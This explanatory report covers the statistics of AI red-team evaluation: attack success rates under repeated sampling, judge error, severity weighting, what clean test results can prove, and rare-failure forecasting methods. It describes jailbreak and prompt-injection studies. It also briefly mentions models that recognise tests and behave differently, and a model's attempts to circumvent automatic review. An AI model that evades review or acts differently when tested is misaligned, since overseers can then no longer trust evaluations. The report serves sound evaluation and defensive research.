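A tester may try each attack goal once or several hundred times, and often records a success if any attempt works. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

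1 − (1 − p)^k

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in k = 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98 percent. The rate rises from 1 percent to 98 percent only because there are more attempts, while the system's vulnerability stays the same.

The paper that introduced a method called Generation Exploitation reported an attack success rate of 89 percent against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31 percent for a rival method. But Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method collected 392 responses to each request (eight under each of 49 settings) and used software to pick the most promising one, while the rival method had only one response per request. The new method may still be better, but this comparison doesn't show that it is.

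When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment and increased the randomness of the model's responses, the chance of success on a single try stayed near 20 percent at almost every setting, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose. More randomness made some requests less likely to succeed but gave others a small chance where they had previously had almost none. Even a request that succeeds only 2 percent of the time has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 49 tries.

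They then took 160 plain requests from another study and put each one to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a high randomness setting and without any attack. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had scored 88 percent on that model, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the judges differed. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result doesn't show how current models behave. It does show a problem with the measurement, because repeating a plain request can produce a success rate close to that of a sophisticated attack.

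The number of attempts can also change which attack looks strongest. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request with one that wraps the request in a science-fiction story. Against Vicuna, an older model, the rewriting attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher under the original settings, but 50 points lower when they limited both attacks to five responses per goal. They also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

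The formula is only a starting point, as results from a more recent model show. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a prompt injection attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on one attempt and 78.6 percent of the time within 200 attempts. The formula would put the second figure at practically 100 percent, probably because it assumes a single value of p when some attack scenarios were much harder than others. In a constrained coding environment, the same kind of attack failed on all 200 attempts, so a company could not sensibly record a single ASR for the model.

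Two invented systems make the difference clearer:

| System | Chance of success per attempt | ASR with 1 attempt | ASR with 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 percent for every goal | 1 percent | 98 percent |
| B | Certain for one goal in 100, zero for the rest | 1 percent | 1 percent |

Two systems can have the same single-attempt attack success rate (ASR) even if a persistent attacker can get almost anything out of one, while the other has a single hole that its developer could presumably patch. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) partly addresses this with a method that records several attempts at each goal, estimates how the chance of success varies between goals, and uses that estimate to predict the ASR for much larger numbers of attempts.

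*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal as achieved only if every attempt succeeds, whereas the usual rule requires only one success. The stricter rule measures how dependable an attack is. For an attack that works 90 percent of the time, ten attempts give an ASR of 35 percent under the stricter rule and almost 100 percent under the usual one. A company worried about unauthorised payments should probably prefer the usual rule, since one payment is enough to cause a loss.

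Neither rule measures the attacker's effort. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes that the standard ASR counts an attack that works on the first query the same as one that uses the whole budget, and proposes a discount for each additional step. This matters if, as Microsoft's testers argued, the realistic aim of a defence is to make attacks expensive. None of these formulas describes an attacker who learns from each refusal, because that attacker's attempts are not independent.

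### Who decides what counts as a success?

Even with the same number of attempts, two ASRs can differ because the judge makes mistakes. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of genuine successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. For one response per goal, the expected ASR is

t × α + f × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally vulnerable, with a true rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the responses from each. The expected ASRs are nevertheless 46 and 60 percent. Those figures are enough to work out the judge's errors:

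| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Genuine successes recognised | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless responses wrongly flagged | 16% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy of the judge | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

For system B, the calculation is 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.60. A buyer comparing the two ASRs would choose system A for no good reason. This can happen in practice because judges react to a model's style. One research team found that its judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

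The choice of judge can matter even more than the judge's error rate. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The ASR was 96.0 percent when the judge counted any response without a familiar refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7 percent when a language model assessed whether the response was specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

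A judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose a system never produces anything harmful, but its judge wrongly flags 1 percent of responses at random. A tester who collects 392 responses per goal, and counts a goal as achieved if any response is flagged, will report an ASR of about 98 percent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found a real case of this. One popular attack makes up to 10,000 variations of each request and keeps whatever the judge flags. It appeared to be the strongest attack in one comparison but was the weakest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

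That audit used 6,642 human labels and found that four automated judges did little better than chance on the outputs of attacked models. The labellers saw only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, so the result applies to an unusually difficult set of cases and is little evidence about the harmful responses that judges miss.

If testers publish a judge's error rates, a reader can in principle calculate the true rate from the ASR, but only if those error rates were measured on responses similar to the ones in the test. Maple and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 859 responses. It missed 16.4 percent of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones. With those error rates, even a perfectly safe system would have an expected ASR of 37.9 percent, but the benchmark's overall rate under attack was only 18.65 percent. The judge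 must therefore have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe responses on the benchmark than in the labelled set. Maple and colleagues warn readers not to treat the absolute rates as precise.

### Equal weight for unequal harm

An ASR would leave out severity even with a perfect judge and a fixed number of attempts. It is the share of goals that the attacks achieved, so each success raises it by the same amount. In the email-agent example, the unauthorised payment counts as much as the disclosure of one customer's name.

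MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the jailbreak benchmark, collects more detail than an attack success rate shows, then discards it. Its judge gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats a harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gives practical help. For most types of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation. An answer that excuses a crime without explaining how to commit it therefore gets the same "violating" verdict as one with usable instructions.

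The benchmark covers eleven types of harm, with 24 requests for each. These are some of the rates that Maple and colleagues report, averaged over eight models:

| Type of harm | Unsafe responses to plain requests | Unsafe responses under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% |
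| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |
| All eleven types | 11.08% | 18.65% |

The bottom row leaves out arguably the most important result, the difference between categories. Attacks raised the overall rate by less than 8 percentage points, but they raised the rates for weapons and violent crimes by 14 and 15 points. When asked plainly, models had refused these requests more reliably than any others, so the attacks had the most refusals to overcome.

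The overall attack success rate gives each type of harm equal weight, so very different results can produce the same figure. If the rate for weapons doubled to 35.70 percent while the rate for intellectual property fell by the same 17.85 points, the overall rate would still be 18.65 percent, even though few people would consider the two changes equally important.

Breaking the figure down by type of harm helps. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recommends looking at results for specific tasks as well as the overall figure. But the breakdown for each model is not always public. MLCommons withholds it, partly because it cannot yet give proper margins of error. A company choosing between the eight models can see an overall grade for each, but not which one is most likely to help with a weapon.

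A higher rate for one type of harm also doesn't prove that a model is weaker there. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that test designers rarely match the difficulty of requests across categories, so the requests in one category may be much harder than those in another. Some requests may not be harmful at all. The 160 requests behind the 83 percent result include a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests on political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, was borderline in seven and was clearly acceptable in two. Some of the successes in their own re-run were therefore probably harmless answers, each counted as a full success.

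### Average and worst-case scores

Reporting the worst result alongside the average can recover some of what the average hides. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) describes EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index, which lets users of a public dashboard switch between the two. The index covers 18 models and 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks. The items fall under four risks from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

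The researchers first give each model the original item, but leave that result out of the final score because the item may have been in the model's training data. They then change the item in four ways, for example by rewording it or by asking the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, they place the request in a simulated workplace with documents, a conversation history and some pressure to complete the task. The results are safety scores, so higher is better, unlike with an ASR. The average score uses all the changed versions, while the worst-case score averages only the lowest result for each item.

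Every model's score falls under the worst-case rule, by between 14.76 and 36.59 points. These five models show how much the choice can matter:

| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.85 | 73.09 | 14.76 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.92 | 73.22 | 16.70 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.35 | 50.28 | 22.07 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.31 | 49.28 | 23.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.42 | 35.83 | 36.59 |

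The last three models have nearly the same average score, but Llama is more than 13 points behind the other two in the worst case. This suggests that its safe behaviour depends much more on how someone phrases the request. An attacker can choose the phrasing, so the worst-case score is more relevant to a security team.

Part of the fall, however, comes simply from counting the lowest of several results. Suppose a model handles each version of an item safely 90 percent of the time, at random. Its average score is 90, but the chance that it handles all five versions safely is 0.9^5, so its worst-case score is only 59. The score falls 31 points even though the model has no particular weakness to any phrasing. The lowest result is also more likely to reflect a mistake by the judge or a badly rewritten item. A human checker found that 83 percent of a sample of changed items still tested the original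 harm, but only 67 percent of those on manipulation did.

The worst-case score here is based on a model's worst response to each item, which is not the same as the most harmful outcome. These responses are averaged with equal weight for every item in a category. The manipulation category, for instance, includes both requests for coordinated political propaganda and a test of whether the model corrects a misattributed quotation. The score therefore adds information about the model's consistency but very little about the severity of its failures.

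The dashboard has a second control that comes a little closer to severity. If s is a model's safety score, c its score on a general capability index and w a weight between 0 and 1 that the user chooses, the final score is

s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

At w = 0, only the safety score counts. As w increases, more capable models lose points, on the reasonable view that risk depends on both what a model can do and how it behaves. The adjustment is crude because it treats all of a model's failures alike.

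Emmerson and colleagues also asked 21 people to explore the dashboard and answer a questionnaire. Twenty agreed that they understood what the displayed score represents, but only 10 agreed that they understood what it does not represent. Only 12 thought the dashboard made clear that one aggregate score is not enough to call an organisation "safe". This was a small convenience sample, and the questionnaire asked people what they believed they understood but did not test their knowledge. The participants had links to every benchmark and a switch for the worst case. Someone who reads an ASR in a control register usually has neither, and may well be at least as confident that they understand it.

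### Tracking one system over time

The best case for the ASR is that a company can use it to check whether its own system is improving. Suppose the company keeps the same requests, number of attempts and judge, and tests the system before and after a repair. The difference between the two expected ASRs is then

(t − f) × (change in the true success rate)

If the judge is more likely to flag a genuine success than a harmless response, the measured ASR rises and falls with the true rate, though the judge's errors make the changes look smaller. With the judge from system B above, a fall in the true rate from 50 to 40 percent appears as a fall from 60 to 54 percent. An engineer can therefore still use the ASR to check whether a repair helped.

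Developers use attack success rates to make comparisons. Anthropic ranks its Mythos 5 model between two other Claude models on the same coding and computer-use safety tests, which is more informative than any of the scores alone. MLCommons makes a comparison within a single test by giving a model each request with and without an attack and reporting the difference. This separates the effect of the attack from the model's ordinary rate of unsafe answers.

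A measurement can stop being valid even if the procedure stays fixed. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a developer whose new training data happens to include the test. The score improves, but the system may be no better on anything else. MLCommons keeps its attacks secret partly to prevent this. An update can also change a model's style enough to alter the judge's errors, so t and f are no longer constant and the simple formula fails.

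Organisations also change their tests, often for good reasons. In version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses from text models by 19.8 percentage points, compared with 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues caution that this drop is not direct evidence of safer models, because they had changed the models, the requests, the attacks and the judge. A compliance dashboard that stored only the two figures would show a drop of more than half but not the changes to the test.

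## Can a clean test rule out a rare catastrophic failure?

An attack success rate of zero is the easiest result to record as satisfying a control, since it meets any threshold a company might set. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, lists attempts by the model to circumvent an automatic review at 0.0 percent. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) cite that figure in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* and write of a similar result in their own tests that "zero is not a rate". A clean result, meaning a test in which nobody observed a harmful output, is compatible with a range of failure rates, and the width of that range depends mainly on the number of trials.

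### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share p of all prompts of some kind, and testers draw n of those prompts independently. The system gets through each one with probability 1 − p, so the chance of a clean result is

(1 − p)^n

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this formula to AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 59 percent chance (0.999^520) of passing all 520.

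The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate after a clean result. By convention, statisticians look for the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the "rule of three", works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out for medical researchers in 1983. For 520 clean prompts the limit is 0.57 percent, or about one failure in 174. For 2,100 prompts, the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviews, it is 0.14 percent.

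The 0.57 percent limit means that a system with a higher failure rate would fail at least one prompt in at least 95 percent of such tests. The chance that this particular system is below the limit need not be 95 percent, because it depends on what people knew about the system beforehand.

The limit also assumes that the judge catches every harmful response. With the MLCommons judge, which missed 16.4 percent of harmful responses, 520 clean verdicts would support a limit no lower than about 0.69 percent.

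### What "rare" means at scale

A small failure rate can still produce many failures if people use the system often enough. This table shows how many failures four different rates would produce over a million uses, assuming the uses resemble the test prompts.

| Failure rate | Chance of passing 520 prompts | Expected failures in 1 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 1,000 |
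| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 10 |

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, even a failure that occurred in one message in a million would happen about 2,500 times a day. By the rule of three, a test would need about 3 million prompts without a failure to lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million.

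How worrying these numbers are depends on the failure. Ten usable sets of instructions for a weapon in a million conversations are clearly a reason to withdraw a product, but ten mild insults hardly are. Even if the email agent from the earlier example had passed all 400 of its fixed tests, the rule of three would still allow for up to about 75 unauthorised payments in every 10,000 hostile emails.

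### How far should a clean result change someone's mind?

An upper limit describes the worst rate that remains plausible, but a regulator may also want to know how much safer a system looks after the test than before. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the odds someone gave before the test by this ratio gives the odds they should hold afterwards.

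Kaur's two hypotheses are that the system fails at some elevated rate p, or that it fails at half that rate, which counts as acceptable. For a clean result, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

A test of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely to produce no failures if the failure rate is one in 1,000 as it is if the rate is one in 2,000. Someone who had considered the two rates equally likely would now put the probability of the higher rate at 44 percent. If one prompt had failed, the ratio would have been 1.54 and the probability 61 percent. Neither result should change anyone's mind very much.

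The balance shifts as failures become more common. The table uses Kaur's figures for 520 prompts to show by what factor each result favours one hypothesis over the other.

| Elevated rate | Clean result | Exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Favours the lower rate by 13.7 | Favours the lower rate by 6.8 |
| 1 in 200 | Favours the lower rate by 3.7 | Favours the lower rate by 1.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Favours the lower rate by 1.3 | Favours the higher rate by 1.5 |
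| 1 in 10,000 | Favours the lower rate by 1.03 | Favours the higher rate by 1.9 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Favours the lower rate by 1.003 | Favours the higher rate by 2.0 |

A clean result and a single failure carry equal weight where p is approximately (ln 2)/n, which for 520 prompts is 1.33 in 1,000. The clean result is the stronger evidence when p is above this value, and the weaker when p is below it. This is because a clean result would be surprising from a system that normally fails five times in a test, but expected from one that normally fails once in two hundred such tests.

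Kaur uses the crossing point to argue against people who dismiss benchmarks altogether, and the calculation is persuasive on that point. But the claim that a clean result can end up "outweighing a single reproduced failure" needs qualifying. When the higher rate is above about 2.7 in 1,000, one failure in 520 prompts is itself reassuring, because that rate would have produced more. Both results are therefore reassuring in the top two rows of the table. A clean result outweighs a failure that points the other way only in the narrow band where the higher rate is between 1.33 and 2.67 in 1,000.

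### How many prompts would be enough?

Kaur also calculates how many prompts a tester would need to support a given claim, assuming that none of them fails.

| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the elevated rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
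| The odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough to support the first three claims in the left-hand column but none in the other columns. A clean test of any size supports some upper limit on the failure rate, so a developer with 520 clean results can always report a true limit, though it may not be what readers want to know.

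Comparing failure rates takes more data. If one model fails once in 100 prompts and another fails half as often, testers would need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* about models that score almost perfectly on existing benchmarks. Telling 99.9 percent reliability from 99.999 percent takes a prohibitive number of direct samples, even though the first system fails a hundred times as often.

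When testers can run only a limited number of prompts, a clean result tells them little about failures below a certain rate. Kaur sets the limit at 100,000 independent prompts and asks only that a clean result halve the odds. The threshold is then about 1.4 in 100,000, or one failure in 72,000 prompts. For rarer failures, a larger static test within the budget doesn't help, and the case for safety has to rest on other evidence.

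The 100,000 figure is a judgement about cost, and cheaper testing would move the boundary. It is still plausible, since OpenAI used about that many synthetic prompts to look for deception in its o1 model in 2024. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, lies below the boundary. Nobody has good measurements of those rates, so a company cannot tell from the table which column its system belongs in.

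When a clean test is used to certify against a catastrophe, the catastrophe's possible rarity is a bigger obstacle than its severity. Severity only affects how far a clean result must lower the odds that the system is unsafe. If releasing an unsafe system would be L times as bad as a needless delay, someone who starts at even odds should require a clean result to cut those odds by a factor of L. A regulator who sets L at 100 needs the number of prompts in the bottom row of the table. Raising L to a million, for a catastrophe, only triples that number, because the sample size grows with the logarithm of L. But a failure ten times as rare needs ten times as many prompts.

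### Half the rate, or none at all

Much of this depends on comparing a failure rate with half that rate. Kaur chose that comparison because a 50 percent reduction is the improvement safety reports most often claim. It makes sense for such claims but suits catastrophes less well. If a model gave usable help with a weapon once in 10,000 requests, few people would accept a successor that did so once in 20,000.

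Changing the comparison moves the crossing point. If the acceptable rate is a fraction r of the elevated one, the two results carry equal weight at approximately

ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r))

With 520 prompts, this is 1.33 in 1,000 when r is one half, as given earlier, and about 2.5 in 1,000 when r is one tenth. It grows without limit as r approaches zero, so if the acceptable rate is zero, a genuine failure always outweighs a clean result.

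Kaur treats this last case separately, asking whether a system can produce an output at all. A reproduced finding multiplies the odds that it can by 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the finding is a false alarm. Once several people have reproduced the output and checked that it is harmful, ε is tiny and the question is practically settled. A clean result barely changes the odds, because a capable system could easily have passed.

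Kaur rightly warns against comparing that large number with the modest ratio for a clean result under the half-rate comparison, since the two apply to different questions. But the asymmetry remains in a fair comparison. Suppose the failure rate is either one in 1,000 or zero, and testers would wrongly report a failure in 1 percent of tests. A clean test of 520 prompts then reduces the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 1.7, while a reported failure multiplies them by about 41.

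The right comparison for a compliance team depends on the decision it is making. Half-rates are useful for checking whether this quarter's model is better than last quarter's. But one verified payment is enough to show that someone can make the email agent pay them, and another 520 clean prompts would not overturn that finding unless the company had also fixed the cause.

### When the trial is a whole campaign

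The calculations so far count each prompt as a trial. Kaur treats an adaptive campaign as a single trial, even if it contains a hundred messages. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Counting every message would inflate n a hundredfold in that case, and the error always favours whoever wants the system to pass.

Campaigns are expensive, so testers will usually run only a few. If five independent campaigns against the email agent all failed, the exact upper limit on the success rate would be 45 percent. Despite this high limit, five failed campaigns can be strong evidence that the agent is safe if the attack usually succeeds against unsafe systems and fails against safe ones.

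Let q1 be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, and q0 the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Each failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − q1)/(1 − q0). These are Kaur's illustrative values, with the results expressed as odds:

| Success against unsafe systems | Success against acceptable systems | Odds fall after one failed campaign | Odds fall after five |
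|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 times | 59,049 times |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 times | 7.6 times |
| 90% | 90% | No change | No change |

An attack can succeed against an acceptable system because the judge raises a false alarm, or because the attack works on nearly every system. The attack in the bottom row would have a high success rate, but we would learn nothing about the system from a day on which it failed. A day on which the attack in the top row failed would give roughly as much evidence as 4,400 clean static prompts, at an elevated rate of one in 1,000. That equivalence shouldn't be taken too literally, since Kaur invented the campaign's success rates and no real red team has shown that it can distinguish acceptable systems from unacceptable ones this well.

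To estimate q1, testers need a positive control, a system known to have the weakness. For the email agent, they can use the version from before the repair, against which four of five campaigns succeeded. Suppose the true rate for that version is 80 percent, and that the same attack would succeed 10 percent of the time against a properly repaired agent. Five failed campaigns after the repair would then cut the odds that the old weakness remains by a factor of about 1,800. The 45 percent limit would still apply to the agent's overall rate. The company would have excellent evidence that it had fixed this problem, but very little evidence about how often this kind of attack would succeed if the agent had some other weakness.

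Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them. Estimating q0 is harder still, because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. A further problem, particular to AI, is that some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. If the model under test does this and the reference model doesn't, the measured q1 is too high and a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

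### Prompts that are not independent

Static tests have their own version of the counting problem. Test designers often write prompts from a limited number of templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse its near-copies. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average size of a group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within it. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then be worth about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise from 0.57 percent to roughly 2 percent. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a fuller statistical model for formal reporting.

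An older Anthropic disclosure shows how this can confuse readers. For Claude 2, Anthropic reported four problem cases among 328 prompts but had sampled five responses to each prompt. The document doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can calculate the share of prompts that caused a problem but not the share of responses that were harmful. The share of responses matters because users receive responses.

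More fundamentally, a clean result bounds failures only on prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. On a standard measure of word similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another but only 0.057 against the real queries. The benchmarks may still be good tests of misuse if their prompts resemble what attackers send, but Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

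Assumptions about typical traffic don't hold for an attacker who adapts. Suppose one phrasing in a million makes the email agent pay. A tester who draws phrasings at random will almost certainly see a clean result, but an attacker who finds that phrasing can reuse it and make the agent fail nearly every time.

### Forecasting from near misses

These limits apply to tests that record only whether each prompt failed. Such tests miss differences in risk between prompts that received safe responses. One prompt may have had no chance of producing a harmful response, while another had a chance of one in fifty. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these differences to predict failures too rare to appear in a test of limited size.

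They call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in the test, either from the model's own token probabilities or by sampling many responses.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
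4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the share that matters in deployment, such as the top one in 100,000.

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, gives a reason to expect a straight line, at least for many distributions. Engineers use it to estimate the height of floods higher than any on record.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time across all settings, and 86 percent of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

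This is an answer to the claim that a small clean test is worthless, but the forecast has a wide margin of error. Jones and colleagues mostly used stand-ins for harm, such as the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling full responses took a lot of compute. Their forecasts covered up to three orders of magnitude more queries than the test. They think the method would extend to billions of queries, but they did not check. They also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries and that attackers do not adapt, so their forecasts do not cover the six-hour attack on the email agent.

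*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines when such forecasts go wrong. The method typically overestimates the risk, which is the safer direction. It underestimates the risk when a rare kind of input has a high failure rate and is common enough to turn up in deployment but too rare to appear in the test. In one example, a small model had to keep a password secret. The forecast for the worst prompt corresponded to about a 35 percent chance of a leak, but the actual figure was about 93 percent.

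Schwarzer and Niekum built that test to contain such an input, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises naturally. But many of the catastrophes people worry about would also have an unusual trigger and no near misses beforehand. When they examined a million real conversations, they also found that the shape of the tail varied greatly with the measure and the sample size. They propose training models to make their failures easier to forecast, which worked in two small experiments.

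### Sampling from a less safe model

Another approach is to make the failure common, measure its rate, and calculate how rare it was originally. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do this with importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect its responses, and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful response half the time, and each of those responses is 5,000 times less likely from the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful responses is then 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000.

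The method estimated rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing. Repeating plain requests produced harmful responses to many more of them, as it did with Llama 2 in the earlier example. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests on a single try, but to 74 percent at least once in 10,000 tries, though judge errors may explain part of the increase. One innocuous paraphrase raised a model's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, so an estimate for one wording doesn't reliably predict the risk for another.

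Importance sampling can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces. Reichherzer and colleagues encountered this problem with models trained to write secure code. Their method, ALE, reverses the change that safety training made to a model's word choices and continues in the same direction until insecure code becomes common. It then measures the failure rate and how steeply it is changing at that point, and extrapolates back to estimate the original model's failure rate.

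With about 1,000 labelled samples per measurement, 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failures as rare as a few in 100,000. In one case, the altered model wrote none of the insecure programs seen in direct testing, and importance sampling gave an estimate that was too low by a factor of about 77, while ALE's was only 31 percent too high. Some of ALE's other estimates were also far off, including one that was too low by a factor of eight. These results all come from one 8-billion-parameter model writing short pieces of code, so they are only early evidence about how well the method would estimate the risk of a catastrophic failure.

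Liu and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare outcome without altering the model. Their method pauses partway through generating a batch of responses, copies those that seem to be heading towards the rare outcome, drops some of the others, and adjusts how much each response counts to compensate. They prove that the estimate is right on average even when the method copies the wrong responses, although bad choices make it less precise.

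In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models. Some estimation methods often returned zero because they never found a triggering input. A compliance analyst could easily mistake that zero for a clean result. Parulekar and Liu suggest that audits for catastrophic risk may do better with a method that tends to overestimate, since a false alarm does less harm than a missed failure.

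### What an outside auditor can estimate

Most of these methods need the model's weights, internal activity or token probabilities. Developers have these, but an outside auditor testing a commercial model often has only its responses. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method designed for that situation. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, searches near them for worse ones, and repeats. Multiplying the share kept at each stage gives the overall probability. If three stages each keep one prompt in ten, the final group represents one prompt in 1,000.

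Eshra and colleagues applied RareTrap to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations. On these models they measured excessively long responses, which waste money but are not catastrophic. Length is also easy to score on a scale, which the method requires, but there may be no series of gradually worse responses between a normal email summary and an unauthorised payment. Because the prompts come from a mathematical construction, Eshra and colleagues describe the results as "controlled reference measures" and not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

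A company can avoid some of this guesswork by continuing to measure after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries and using it to forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. Those queries would include any from attackers who had changed tactics, so the forecast could change as users' behavior did. For the email agent, the company would track how close it comes to making payments it shouldn't, and restrict its access to the payment system if the trend looked bad. This would not help if the agent made such a payment without any earlier warning sign.

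## How do severity scores and risk matrices treat extreme harm?

Attack success rates and clean results describe how often a system fails, but a company deciding which findings to fix first also has to judge how bad each one is. Security teams commonly rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), while risk managers often multiply likelihood by severity in a grid called a risk matrix. Both methods account for severity, but they work less well when the harm is extreme.

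### How CVSS calculates a score

FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security response teams, owns CVSS and publishes its specification. Version 3.1 uses eight inputs to calculate a base score from 0 to 10 for each flaw. Four describe how easy the attack is: how remotely an attacker can reach the system (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges the attacker needs first (PR), and whether another person has to do something, such as open a file (UI). Three describe the impact on confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), which roughly mean keeping information secret, keeping it correct and keeping the system running. The last input, scope, records whether the damage spreads to resources under separate control.

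An analyst picks a category for each input, and the specification supplies a number. Each impact is worth 0 for None, 0.22 for Low or 0.56 for High. When the damage does not spread, the formula is

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

If the impact is zero, the base score is zero, no matter how easy the attack is. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or above Critical.

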